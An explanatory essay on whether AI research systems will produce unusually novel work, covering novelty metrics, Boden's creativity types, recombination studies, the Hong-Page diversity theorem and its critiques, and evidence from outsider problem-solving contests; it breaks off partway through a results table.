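# Will AI Systems That Solve Problems Differently From Humans Produce Unusually Novel Research?

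## What counts as novel research

Novelty in research is the degree to which a contribution differs from existing knowledge. *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) adopts roughly this definition after reviewing 37 publications. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) want to know whether AI systems that do research will produce unusually novel work. People trained in one field sometimes solve problems that specialists in another could not, and AI systems approach problems differently from any specialist. Some forecasters therefore expect AI to act like a very large supply of outsiders. Others expect it mainly to combine what people have already written.

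If AI research resembles human research, more of it means faster progress along lines people already follow, and an observer could guess at the next decade by extrapolating present trends at a faster rate. Unusually novel research would also open lines of work that people would have found much later or never, and present trends would be little help in predicting where those lead.

The physicist Mario Krenn has already encountered a small version of the second case. His programs search for designs of physics experiments. Krenn and Champion (2026) recount in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that one program found a new way to entangle photons (to link particles of light so that their states depend on each other), published in 2017. A later program produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that are, in theory, more sensitive than the ones that hundreds of researchers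 had developed over two or three decades. Krenn and two colleagues studied the designs for half a year and confirmed by calculation that they worked, but could not understand why.

### Four meanings of "novel"

Studies of novelty measure at least four different things, and a piece of research can do well on one and badly on another.

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden treats an idea that is new to the person who thought of it as the basic case of novelty. She counts such an idea as psychologically creative no matter how many people had it before. For example, a child who works out for herself something that Euclid proved has had a psychologically creative idea.

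In research, an idea counts as novel only if nobody has had it before, which is a stricter test than being new to whoever produced it. The test is hard to apply to an AI system that has read much of the literature, because the system can reproduce an obscure published idea with no outward sign of copying. A literature search may find the earlier source, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the idea is new.

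An idea may also surprise experts. Zhao and Zhang point out that this depends on the reader, since the same paper can be new to one person and familiar to another. It also depends on the date. Gregor Mendel worked out the principles of heredity in the 1860s, but biologists took 34 years after publication to recognize his work.

Finally, a computer can measure how far a paper lies from earlier work. The best-known method is that of Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*. They took 17.9 million papers and looked at every pair of journals that appeared together in a reference list. For each pair they counted how often authors cited the two together in a given year. Then they shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper fixed, and counted again. The score of a pair is

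$$z = \frac{\text{observed count} - \text{expected count}}{\text{standard deviation of the expected count}}$$

A pair of journals scores above zero if papers cite them together more often than chance would predict, and below zero if papers do so less often. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*. The median score of the journal pairs in a paper's reference list measures how conventional the paper is overall.

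A 1970 paper by the biologist David Baltimore gets a different result on each of the four. Baltimore reported an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, the reverse of the direction that biologists had studied until then. The idea was new to Baltimore, but he only tied for first in the world, because Howard Temin published on the same topic in the same issue of *Nature*. Experts accepted it quickly, and the two men shared a Nobel Prize five years later, though a prize rewards importance at least as much as surprise. The citation measure rates the paper as thoroughly conventional because it drew on standard biology journals. *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord* (Lin, Evans and Wu, 2022) gives it a median score of 266.3. The 1953 paper in which James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the double helix has a median of 4.8, having cited journals of geophysics and meteorology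 as well as chemistry.

Experts and distance measures disagree on far more than one paper. In *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a measure from the subject terms that index biomedical articles, so that a paper scores higher when its terms lie far apart. Papers that experts had tagged as novel on a recommendation site averaged 0.138, against 0.135 for untagged papers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Papers tagged for an interesting hypothesis stood out more, at 0.157 against 0.135. The journal-pair measure did worse, and gave papers tagged "new finding" lower scores than untagged ones. One of the paper's high-scoring examples is a radiology paper on estimating variance without noise. It scores well partly because the terms "Humans" and "Image Processing, Computer-Assisted" seldom occur together in the data, although radiologists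 routinely process images of humans. Distance measures are good for comparing large groups of papers but weak at judging a single one.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

How a new idea comes about is a separate matter from how new it is. Boden describes three routes.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey described the heart as a pump, and early atomic physicists described the atom as a small solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thought with its own rules, such as a theory of chemical molecules. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compares this to a driver leaving the motorway for a small road that was on the map all along. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space. The rule that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms excluded a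 ring structure for benzene. August Kekulé dropped that rule, and chemists spent many years exploring the aromatic compounds that his change had made thinkable.

Boden values exploratory research as well as transformative research. Most of the historically new work that professional scientists do is exploratory, and even Watson and Crick spent most of their time exploring. The line between exploring and transforming is also unclear. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that the old rules forbade, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or deep. Boden recommends asking how creative an idea is, and in which way, instead of whether it is creative.

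In 2009 Boden thought that combination was the easiest of the three kinds of creativity for people but the hardest for computers. A program could pair up concepts "till kingdom come", but it could not identify which pairs were worth keeping, because it lacked the store of associations that any adult has. Language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, have since acquired something like that store by training on text. Whether they can pick out the good pairs is an empirical question.

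### Most invention is recombination

Recombination means making something new by joining existing ideas, methods or findings. Economists have treated it as central to innovation since Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote in the 1930s that development comes from new combinations of existing ingredients. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* builds a model of economic growth on this idea, comparing researchers to plant breeders who cross existing varieties. In that model, growth is limited less by the ability to generate new ideas than by the ability to process the abundance of them.

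There is decent evidence that inventions often combine existing technologies. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes that patent examiners assign to the technologies in each invention. About 77% of the patents have at least two codes. Around 60% of new patents have a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and the other 40% reuse an existing combination. New codes, by contrast, have appeared much more slowly since about 1870.

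The same holds for drugs, whose parts chemists can name exactly. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) broke anti-allergy drugs down into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that govern how a molecule behaves. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs recombined groups from earlier drugs, and 13% introduced a new group. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group drew a stronger stock-market response and more citations from later patents.

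These percentages depend on how finely the parts are divided. If we counted atoms instead of functional groups, every drug would be a recombination, and if we counted whole molecules, none would be. That makes "is AI novel, or does it only recombine?" a poor question. By that test, most human inventors only recombine too. Youn and colleagues describe both the laser and the polymerase chain reaction (the standard method for copying DNA) as assemblies of existing capabilities. Researchers who score ideas have mostly abandoned the dichotomy. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), a benchmark for automated judgement of research ideas, counts a combination that nobody has made before as novel. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) allows for measures of unusual combinations and measures of new entities or concepts.

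### Two better questions

It is more useful to ask how surprising a new result's combination of ideas is, and whether the result opens a research direction, meaning a question or approach that can support many further studies.

Krenn and Champion describe two mathematical proxies for surprise. Shannon's surprisal, −log *p*, is large when an event had a low probability *p*. Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation moves one's beliefs, as the distance between the probabilities one held before and after it. An idea can easily score high on the first and low on the second. Youn and colleagues mention an espresso-making toothbrush as a combination that no inventor would bother with. Its surprisal is very high, but it would change nobody's beliefs. Random pairing produces endless combinations like this, so a high score for unlikeliness is weak evidence of good research unless somebody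 also checks that the idea is worth having.

To measure whether a paper opened a direction, Lin and colleagues use the disruption score. Among later papers, let *n<sub>i</sub>* be the number that cite the paper and none of its references, *n<sub>j</sub>* the number that cite both, and *n<sub>k</sub>* the number that cite only the references. Then

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper but rarely the work that came before it. A negative score means that they tend to cite it together with that earlier work. The double helix paper scores 0.96 and Baltimore's −0.47. The paper reporting the first laboratory observation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted some seventy years earlier, scores −0.58. The 1987 paper that introduced self-organized criticality, a central idea in the study of complex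 systems, scores 0.86. Both have more than 8,000 citations, so citation counts alone would not distinguish them.

How unusual successful papers are depends on how success is measured. Uzzi and colleagues found that the papers most likely to be among the most cited 5% had mostly very conventional pairings in their reference lists, with a few unusual ones. Of these papers, 9.1% became hits, against 5.3% of papers that had unusual pairings but were otherwise less conventional. Lin and colleagues found that 61% of highly atypical papers disrupted their field, against 36% of conventional ones. But the overall correlation between conventionality and disruption was only −0.05, so an unusual reference list does very little to predict how a given paper will fare.

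Disruption scores also typically take about ten years to settle, so no one can yet calculate a meaningful one for recent AI results such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. For now, the second question rests on expert opinion.

### How AI systems learn

Three kinds of AI system come up in the evidence, and their training gives different reasons to expect novelty from each.

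A language model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, set at random. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, mostly by human authors. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. This is Shannon's surprisal again, so this stage of training lowers the surprisal of human writing under the model. The developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, to make it useful to talk to. Neither stage rewards it for ideas that people would not have had.

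A reasoning model starts out as a language model. Its developers then give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or code that has to pass tests. The model writes out many long attempts at each problem, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely. This training rewards correct answers whether or not the working resembles a human's, so the model can drift from the human habits it started with towards methods that are rare in human writing.

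Self-play uses no human examples. The system gets the rules of a game and plays against itself, at first with random moves, and training makes the choices that led to wins more likely. Its opponent improves as it does, so the games keep getting harder. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way. But self-play needs rules that a computer can apply and a clear winner, and most research has neither. The closest research comes is mathematics written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

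### Ways that AI systems might differ from human researchers

Five differences might affect novelty. All of them are hypotheses, and most could cut either way.

Breadth of reading is the difference between AI systems and human researchers that people usually mention first. The scientific literature was growing by more than 1.4 million articles a year when Uzzi and colleagues wrote, and researchers cope by specializing. In 1986 Don Swanson connected separate literatures on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, when no publication had linked fish oil to the disease. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, infers from this that new hypotheses may already be scattered through the published record, unnoticed because nobody can read all of it. An AI system that has read far more than any person might find many such links, but its training in predicting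 the next word might also lead it to offer links that most people would have guessed.

King notes that AI systems run without fatigue. If some ideas have gone undiscovered because reaching them takes a long, dull calculation, such systems should find them, and the results may look more novel than the thinking that produced them.

A human researcher can lose years to a wrong idea, while an AI system's failed attempt uses some computing time. In mathematics and software, where a computer can detect failure quickly, this should favour trying ideas with a small chance of success. The advantage shrinks in laboratory research, where the cells and animals cost the same whoever thought of the experiment.

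Career incentives push researchers towards popular topics. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that scientists do better by publishing in fashionable areas, where citations are plentiful. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study which found that novel papers were less likely to be highly cited in the short run and appeared in less prestigious journals. An AI system has no career to protect, but it learned from text written by people who did, and such people also gave many of the ratings that shaped its answers. It may therefore have absorbed their sense of what a sensible project looks like.

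The last difference is the number of copies. King expects thousands of AI scientists to work together on single problems. Human researchers differ in education and temperament, but copies of one model share the same weights. If the copies tend to give similar answers to the same open question, which researchers call homogeneity, adding more of them will speed up research without broadening it much. Krenn and Champion have a related worry, that hidden biases in the design of artificial scientists will leave whole areas unexplored that are worth investigating.

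## Mathematical models of diverse problem solvers

Extra copies of one AI system broaden research only if some copies can carry on where others have got stuck. Hong and Page (2004) modeled this idea mathematically, with human teams in mind, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They asked whether an organization with a hard problem should hire the twenty applicants with the highest test scores or twenty at random. They gave conditions under which they thought the random twenty would do better, and summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability". The slogan is wrong as a general rule, but a smaller idea in the model still holds, and it applies to AI systems at least as well as to people.

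### How the model works

A problem in the model is a set of possible solutions, each with a value, such as designs for a gasoline engine and their fuel efficiency. A solver starts from one solution and considers a few others. Which ones it considers depends on its perspective (how it represents the solutions) and its heuristic (a rule of thumb for choosing what to try next). Cognitive diversity means differences between solvers in perspective and heuristic. If the solver finds a better solution, it moves there and looks again. It stops when nothing it considers is an improvement, at a solution called a sticking point. A solver's ability is the average value it reaches over all starting points.

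A team can work as a relay, with each solver starting from the solution where the previous one got stuck. The team stops only at a solution that no member can improve.

For example, suppose the best solution is worth 100, and a solver is equally likely to start from any of four others, three worth 60 and one worth 80. Solver A can get to 100 from each of the 60s but can't improve on the 80. Solver D is much weaker because it gets stuck at all three 60s, but it can get from the 80 to 100.

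| Starting solution | A alone | D alone | A and D together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 60 (three of these) | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Worth 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 95 | 70 | 100 |

A second copy of A would add nothing, because it would also get stuck at 80. D adds five points, even though its own average is 25 points lower than A's. If D also got stuck at 80, its average would fall only from 70 to 65, but the team's average would drop back to 95, so D would add nothing. The benefit of combining solvers depends on how much their sticking points overlap, which can't be determined from their separate averages.

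### The theorem

Hong and Page's theorem concerns a pool of solvers that meets four conditions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse, and a solver that has stopped gains nothing by trying again.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver has a higher average than all the rest.

Hong and Page compared two teams of *N*<sub>1</sub> solvers from the same pool. One team has the solvers with the highest average performance among *N* drawn at random, allowing repeats. The other is drawn separately at random. They proved that, with probability one, there are sizes *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N* for which the random team outperforms the team of the best.

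The proof looks at each team in turn. Let *m* be the probability of drawing the rarest solver in the pool. Since somebody can improve on any solution short of the best, the chance that a random solver is stuck there is at most 1 − *m*. The chance that *n* independent solvers are all stuck there is at most

$$(1-m)^n$$

which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. A large enough random team therefore always finds the best solution. As for the team of the best, the more solvers one draws, the more copies of the single top solver turn up. Once *N* is large enough, these copies fill every place on the team. By the first condition they do no better together than one copy does alone, and by the second condition one copy sometimes falls short.

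In this version of the theorem, which assumes a finite number of solutions, the members of the best team are exact copies of one another. Hong and Page say that in a more general version the members are similar.

### The ring simulation

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which has probably persuaded more people than the theorem. They arranged 2,000 positions in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver's heuristic is an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12. A solver with the list (1, 4, 11) checks the position one step ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same four steps ahead, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher value. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such solvers. Hong and Page ranked all of them by average score and compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen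 at random. They repeated this with teams of twenty, and with step sizes of up to 20. The table gives team scores averaged over 50 trials.

| Team size | Longest step | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random teams won each time. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reproduced this result in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They ran teams of nine on 1,000 random rings, and the random team won on 97.6% of them.

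But the simulation makes it easy for diversity to beat ability, because the solvers hardly differ in ability. In one run that Hong and Page describe as representative, the best of the 1,320 solvers averaged 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The random ten were individually only 1.5 points worse than the best ten.

### Is the theorem trivial?

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem can fail when solutions tie. Its formal condition required only that, for each solution short of the best, some solver would move away from it. If solutions B and C have equal value, one solver can move from B to C and another from C back to B, and the team never improves. Ruling out ties repairs the proof. Grim and colleagues note that Page had already added an assumption sufficient to repair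 it in a 2007 book.

The objection that the result is trivial is more serious. The conditions guarantee that the whole pool working together always finds the best solution, that the top solver alone sometimes doesn't, and that adding copies of the top solver doesn't help. It follows immediately that the whole pool beats any number of copies of the top solver.

Thompson illustrates the rest of the proof with a pool of six solvers and a die, where each throw picks one solver. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick all six at least once. The best fifty picks from 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be copies of the top solver. The random fifty then beat the "best" fifty. The proof needs teams much larger than the number of distinct solvers, unlike real hiring, so it has no bearing on choosing twenty people from a thousand different ones.

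Daniel Kuehn defended the theorem in 2017. Grim and colleagues read his reply as showing that most of Thompson's criticism does little damage to the way political theorists use the result. A short proof is also no defect in itself, since every theorem follows from its premises. The problem is Hong and Page's premise that somebody in the pool can always carry on from where the others stopped, because that is what one would want to find out about any real group of researchers.

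Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, took the criticism further by proving the central claim without random draws or copies. The result compares the top solver with a group large enough to include everyone needed to beat it. It doesn't answer Hong and Page's hiring question, which compared the best twenty solvers with a random twenty.

Romaniega also showed that the best solvers need not be alike. Hong and Page thought that ruling out ties between solutions would normally leave a single top solver. Romaniega's counterexample can be illustrated with four equally likely starting points worth 20, 30, 50 and 100. One solver can get from 50 to 100 but gets stuck at 20 and 30. Another can get from 20 or 30 to 50 but no further. Both average 62.5, and together they reach 100 from every starting point. If these two are the best in the pool, then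 the best team is diverse and no random team can beat it.

Romaniega constructed a theorem with the opposite conclusion. In his version, one member's suggestion can cancel another's, so a team can deadlock. A group selected for ability then beats a fully diverse group that has given up only a minimal amount of ability. He uses the theorem to show that the choice of assumptions determines whether ability or diversity wins, and he does not claim that it describes real teams.

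### Diversity or randomness?

Thompson also pointed out that the simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Solvers can look at most 20 positions ahead on a ring of 2,000. About 99 times in 100, the best position will therefore be out of reach from the second-best, and every solver who lands on the second-best will get stuck.

She attributed the random teams' success to randomness. Computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve an algorithm. To test this, she assembled teams of ten with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity. In every case they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

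Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, replied that diverse teams do beat random ones if one measures diversity differently. Hong and Page's measure compares two lists of steps position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different, although both solvers look the same distances ahead. A more useful measure is coverage, the number of different step sizes a team has among its members. Grim and colleagues built teams to maximize coverage, and these teams significantly outperformed random ones. This is good evidence that the random teams won because they had more tools, and that random selection was only a convenient way to get them.

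The same explanation makes the original result less impressive. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) found that the ten random solvers had all twelve step sizes between them in nearly half of cases, and lacked more than two in only 13%. The random team could therefore try nearly everything that anyone in the pool could try. No research group can do this, because there are far more methods than any group could master.

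### When ability wins

Values on the original ring are random, so a solver succeeds there by luck. On one ring in Grim and colleagues' study, all nine top solvers had steps of 4 and 12 in their lists. On the next two rings, no top solver used either. We would not normally call someone an expert if doing well on one problem did not predict how they would do on the next.

To bring expertise into the model, Grim and colleagues smoothed the rings by giving random values only to positions some distance apart and joining these with straight slopes. A solver's score on one ring then began to predict its score on another. Nearly all the top solvers now had a step of 1, which helps them climb a slope to its peak. As the rings became smoother, nearly all also had a step of 12, which helps them jump across a valley. The team of top solvers beat the random team once the random values were more than about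 four positions apart on average, but the margin was small. At an average spacing of six, the top solvers scored 0.760 and the random team scored 0.756.

Random teams again beat teams of top solvers on smooth rings when the longest available step was at least roughly three times the spacing, because the top solvers then covered a smaller share of the available steps. Random teams also gained when all members searched at once and the team continued from the best result, instead of members taking turns. Teams that mixed top solvers with random ones did better in many respects than teams of either kind.

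Reijula and Kuorikoski found a similar trade-off after adding a staircase to the ring, a series of rising values that solvers with the right steps could climb. Teams of top solvers did best when the team was small and the staircase needed few different steps. Random teams had a slight advantage when the team was large and the staircase was complicated.

*Ability and Diversity of Skills*, by Geller and Misiurewicz, models problem solvers as having sets of skills. Each solver has a certain chance of making progress with each skill, and a problem is harder when fewer skills would help with it. Take an example with twenty skills and two pairs of solvers. In the strong pair, both solvers have the same two skills, and each skill works 70% of the time on problems where it would help. In the diverse pair, each solver has two skills that the other lacks, and each works 50% of the time. When only one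 of the twenty skills would help, the paper's formula gives the diverse pair a 10% chance of making progress and the strong pair 9.1%. When all twenty would help, the strong pair succeeds 99% of the time and the diverse pair 94%. More ability helps if diversity stays the same, and more diversity helps if ability stays the same. In this example, diversity matters more on hard problems, which are the ones outsiders are supposed to solve.

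### What survives

Barrett (2025), who is interested in democratic decisions, accepts in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that Hong and Page's theorem does not literally apply in realistic cases and that diversity does not really trump ability. The part of their model that still holds is what Barrett calls baton-passing. Groups can make progress when one member picks up where another left off, and diversity sometimes makes this possible.

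The solvers in Hong and Page's model can build on one another's work because, as Romaniega points out, they all agree on the value of every solution. Each solver therefore recognizes the previous one's progress and keeps it. Mathematics written in Lean comes fairly close to this, although it is often unclear how much a half-finished proof is worth. In most sciences, specialists may well dismiss an outsider's partial result because they do not see it as progress. The set of solutions in the model is also fixed, so the model covers what Boden called exploratory creativity but not changes to the rules that define the set.

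One of Thompson's criticisms is weaker for AI than for people. She objected to treating solvers as exact copies, because ten copies of an algorithm, unlike ten people, would paint the same wall of a house ten times. A developer, however, can run ten thousand copies of one model. These are not quite clones in the theorem's sense, since language models usually choose their words partly at random and copies can divide up a task. But if they tend to fail on the same problems, they are closer to Hong and Page's clones than any group of people would be.

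### More combinations than anyone can test

Solvers in these models learn the value of a solution just by looking at it, but in research it takes time and money to find out whether an idea is any good. Weitzman's model of recombinant growth starts from that assumption.

With *n* ideas there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs: 45 pairs for ten ideas, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. If researchers could turn a fixed share of new pairs into new ideas, and those ideas formed pairs in turn, knowledge would grow faster than any exponential. In Weitzman's model, the cost of developing each pair prevents this. Let *H* be the number of untried pairs, *J* the total spending on developing them, and π(*J*/*H*) the chance that a pair succeeds given its share of the money. Then

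$$\text{new ideas} = H \,\pi\!\left(\frac{J}{H}\right)$$

As *H* grows without limit, the right-hand side approaches π′(0)·*J*, which does not depend on *H*. Here π′(0) is the rate at which success increases with the first bit of spending on a pair. For example, let π(*x*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> and spend 100 units. This yields about 63 new ideas with 100 untried pairs and about 99.5 with 10,000. A hundred times as many pairs gives only 57% more ideas, and adding more pairs could not push the total past 100.

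If this is right, an AI system that only proposes more combinations will do little for a field that already has plenty. But Weitzman treats all untried pairs as equally promising, and a system that could identify the pairs worth testing would be valuable. The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl modelled this in *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2018). They count combinations of any size, so ten ideas give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million. AI can help by letting a researcher draw on more of the existing knowledge or by predicting better which combinations will work.

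In their later model, from *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024), a researcher ranks candidates by predicted success and tests them in order until another test isn't worth the cost. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate molecules work and a laboratory can afford 20 tests. Testing at random finds a working molecule about 18% of the time. If each of a prediction system's top 20 molecules has a 5% chance of working, testing those instead raises the figure to about 64%. With money for only two tests, the same system raises the chance from 2% to about 10%. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl accordingly warn that better predictions may not bring gains without more capacity for testing.

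Better selection produces more successes, but not necessarily more novelty. A system that learned from past research may rank combinations highly because they resemble what worked before. Its predictions could be accurate on average and still rank the most surprising ideas near the bottom. If every laboratory used the same system, they would all test nearly the same top 20 combinations, which is again the problem of shared sticking points.

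### What to measure in AI systems

Average scores are a poor guide to what a new solver would add. Suppose two AI systems each solve 80% of a set of problems. If they fail on the same fifth, then together they still solve 80%. If their failures are independent they solve 96%, and if no problem defeats both they solve all of them. The gain from adding system D to system A is

$$P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{D succeeds} \mid \text{A fails})$$

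and estimating the second term takes results problem by problem. Researchers need this number for AI systems paired with human specialists, and separately for AI systems paired with one another, which some have begun to measure. The two could come out very differently. If AI systems fail in different places from people but in the same places as each other, the first system to enter a field would contribute a great deal and the tenth almost nothing.

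A partial solution is useful only to someone who recognizes its value, so researchers also need to know whether AI systems and people can tell when the other has made progress. For example, a specialist might have to judge an unfamiliar approach that an AI system has left half finished.

For recombination, the number to estimate is how much more often a system's top-ranked ideas succeed than ideas picked at random or by specialists. It would need to be estimated separately for conventional and unusual ideas, because a system could rank conventional ideas well but be useless at ranking unusual ones. The check for unusual ideas is awkward because finding out whether a system misses good ones means paying to test ideas it ranked low.

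## Human outsiders in contests and in the scientific record

There are data on whether human outsiders, people whose training or standing lies outside a problem's field, can make progress where insiders got stuck. Sociologists who traced the origins of major advances in medicine, molecular biology and protein crystallography often found that they came from outsiders. This is weak evidence because studies that start from breakthroughs leave out the outsiders who tried and failed. Contests are more informative because they also record unsuccessful entrants.

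### A contest open to anyone

Broadcast search means publishing a problem so that anyone can submit a solution. The British Parliament did this in 1714, when it offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, thought the solution had to come from astronomy. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with a clock.

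InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly, began running contests of this kind online in 2001. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) analysed 166 of them in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*. The problems came from the laboratories of 26 firms in 10 countries. The firms' own scientists had been unable to solve most of them, in some cases for several years. For each problem, the firm published a two- or three-page description, the criteria for a solution and the prize, which averaged about $30,000. InnoCentive did not screen solvers, and the firms judged entries without knowing who had sent them.

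Up to 80,000 people had registered as solvers. Of these, 14,659 opened the full description of at least one problem, and 993 submitted a solution. The firms declared 49 of the 166 problems solved (29.5%) and paid prizes to 59 people. The 29.5% is a rough estimate of how often outsiders succeed when insiders have failed, although the outsiders included specialists who worked elsewhere.

To find out who won, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed everyone who had submitted a solution, and 320 people completed the survey. It asked whether the problem was inside the solver's field of expertise (1), at its boundary (4) or outside it (7). To correct for solvers choosing whether to enter, the analysis also used data on more than 12,000 people who had opened a problem. Solvers who placed the problem further from their own field were more likely to win, by 3.3% for each step on the scale according to Jeppesen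 and Lakhani. Judging by the size of their coefficients, they mean percentage points.

The evidence for this effect is weak. The average answer was 2.9, so most solvers thought the problem lay fairly close to their own field, and the study mostly compares insiders with near outsiders rather than with complete strangers. The raw correlation between distance and winning was only 0.09. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out entries by teams, the effect shrank slightly and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11).

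### The result for women

Jeppesen and Lakhani also looked at social distance. They expected women to bring less conventional approaches because earlier research had found that scientific institutions often kept talented women out of central positions. In their model, being a woman raised the chance of winning by 23.4%, which again appears to mean percentage points.

The complete contest records show a much smaller gap. Nine of the 113 women who submitted solutions won (8%), compared with 50 of the 880 men (just under 6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The gap looked larger in the survey because seven of the nine winning women answered, compared with 25 of the 104 women who lost. Jeppesen and Lakhani tested for this kind of imbalance and found nothing significant, but with nine winning women, the test could have detected only a very large imbalance.

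If the gap is real, unconventional thinking is only one possible explanation. Women made up 15.6% of the people who opened a problem but 11.4% of those who submitted a solution. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that women may have entered only when they were very confident, and that equally talented men already had good positions and no time for contests.

### What the winners did

About 72% of winners said that they had built their solution partly or wholly on earlier ones, their own or other people's. For example, one firm could not work out whether a tissue change it had seen in its research was a sign of toxicity, even after consulting specialists inside and outside the company. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods that were common in her field. In another contest, a firm wanted a way to deliver a food-grade polymer and accepted four solutions that worked by different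 mechanisms. They came from an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist.

Winners also reported spending an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for losers. They tended to list fewer scientific interests, so the typical successful outsider was a specialist from another field rather than a generalist.

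Lakhani (2006), in *The Core and the Periphery in Distributed and Self-Organizing Innovation Systems*, had already studied the same contests and found that the problems that got solved were the ones that attracted specialized solvers with diverse interests. He also studied the volunteers who write PostgreSQL, a free database program. People outside the core team wrote most of the features that did something new, while core members concentrated on improving the program's performance. Core members also discussed and refined what outsiders contributed, so the two groups depended on each other.

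### Why contests flatter outsiders

The contests probably favour outsiders more than ordinary research does, because the people who entered had read the problem's description and decided that they knew something useful. Only about 7% of those who opened a problem ever submitted a solution. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn that their result depends on this self-selection. A crystallographer chosen at random would probably be of little use to a toxicologist, and they note that in a wider sample success might rise with distance from the problem's field and then fall.

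The firms also chose to publish problems that their own laboratories had failed to solve with standard methods. If nobody had tried the problems yet, insiders would presumably have solved most of the easy ones, and the same outsiders would have looked much worse. Jeppesen and Lakhani add that a firm tired of its own approaches may have preferred entries that looked different.

The result is still useful, because research also has problems that the usual methods have failed to solve, and those are the problems for which one would want an outsider. But we can't infer from the contests how outsiders would do across a whole field.

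### Does the distance effect replicate?

Acar and van den Ende (2016), in *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, asked the same question about distance on the same platform, using data on 230 solvers in contests from December 2009 to May 2012 that had a declared winner. This time distance by itself did not predict winning, but hours of effort did. The odds ratio for each step of distance was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.29), where 1 means no effect.

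Acar and van den Ende expected the value of distance from the field to depend on how people searched. They asked solvers whether they had drawn on a single domain of knowledge or a wide variety. Among solvers who worked hard and kept to a narrow range of knowledge, those further from the field were more likely to win. The reverse was true among solvers who worked hard and drew on many domains. Distance hardly mattered among those who put in little effort.

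Their explanation is that insiders have to look around to escape the usual answers, whereas outsiders already have something unusual and need to spend their time connecting it to the problem. This fits what the earlier winners said about their work. But the finding rests on an interaction between three variables in a sample of about 220 people who rated themselves, and such interactions often fail to replicate.

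### An experiment with roofers, carpenters and skaters

An experiment can remove the self-selection. Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, telephoned random samples of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters. All three groups use safety gear so uncomfortable that people often leave it off. Roofers' belts dig into the skin, carpenters' masks make them sweat, and skaters' kneepads restrict movement.

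Each of the 213 participants had up to five minutes to improve each of the three kinds of gear, in random order. Every participant was an insider on one problem and an outsider on the other two, so a difference in talent between insiders and outsiders could not explain the result. Experts from each market rated the 639 ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing who had suggested them. The table gives the average ratings, adjusted for participants' other characteristics, in standard deviations above or below the average idea.

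| Who had the idea | Novelty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| People from the market itself | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| People from a similar market (roofers and carpenters helping each other) | −0.01 | 0.01 |
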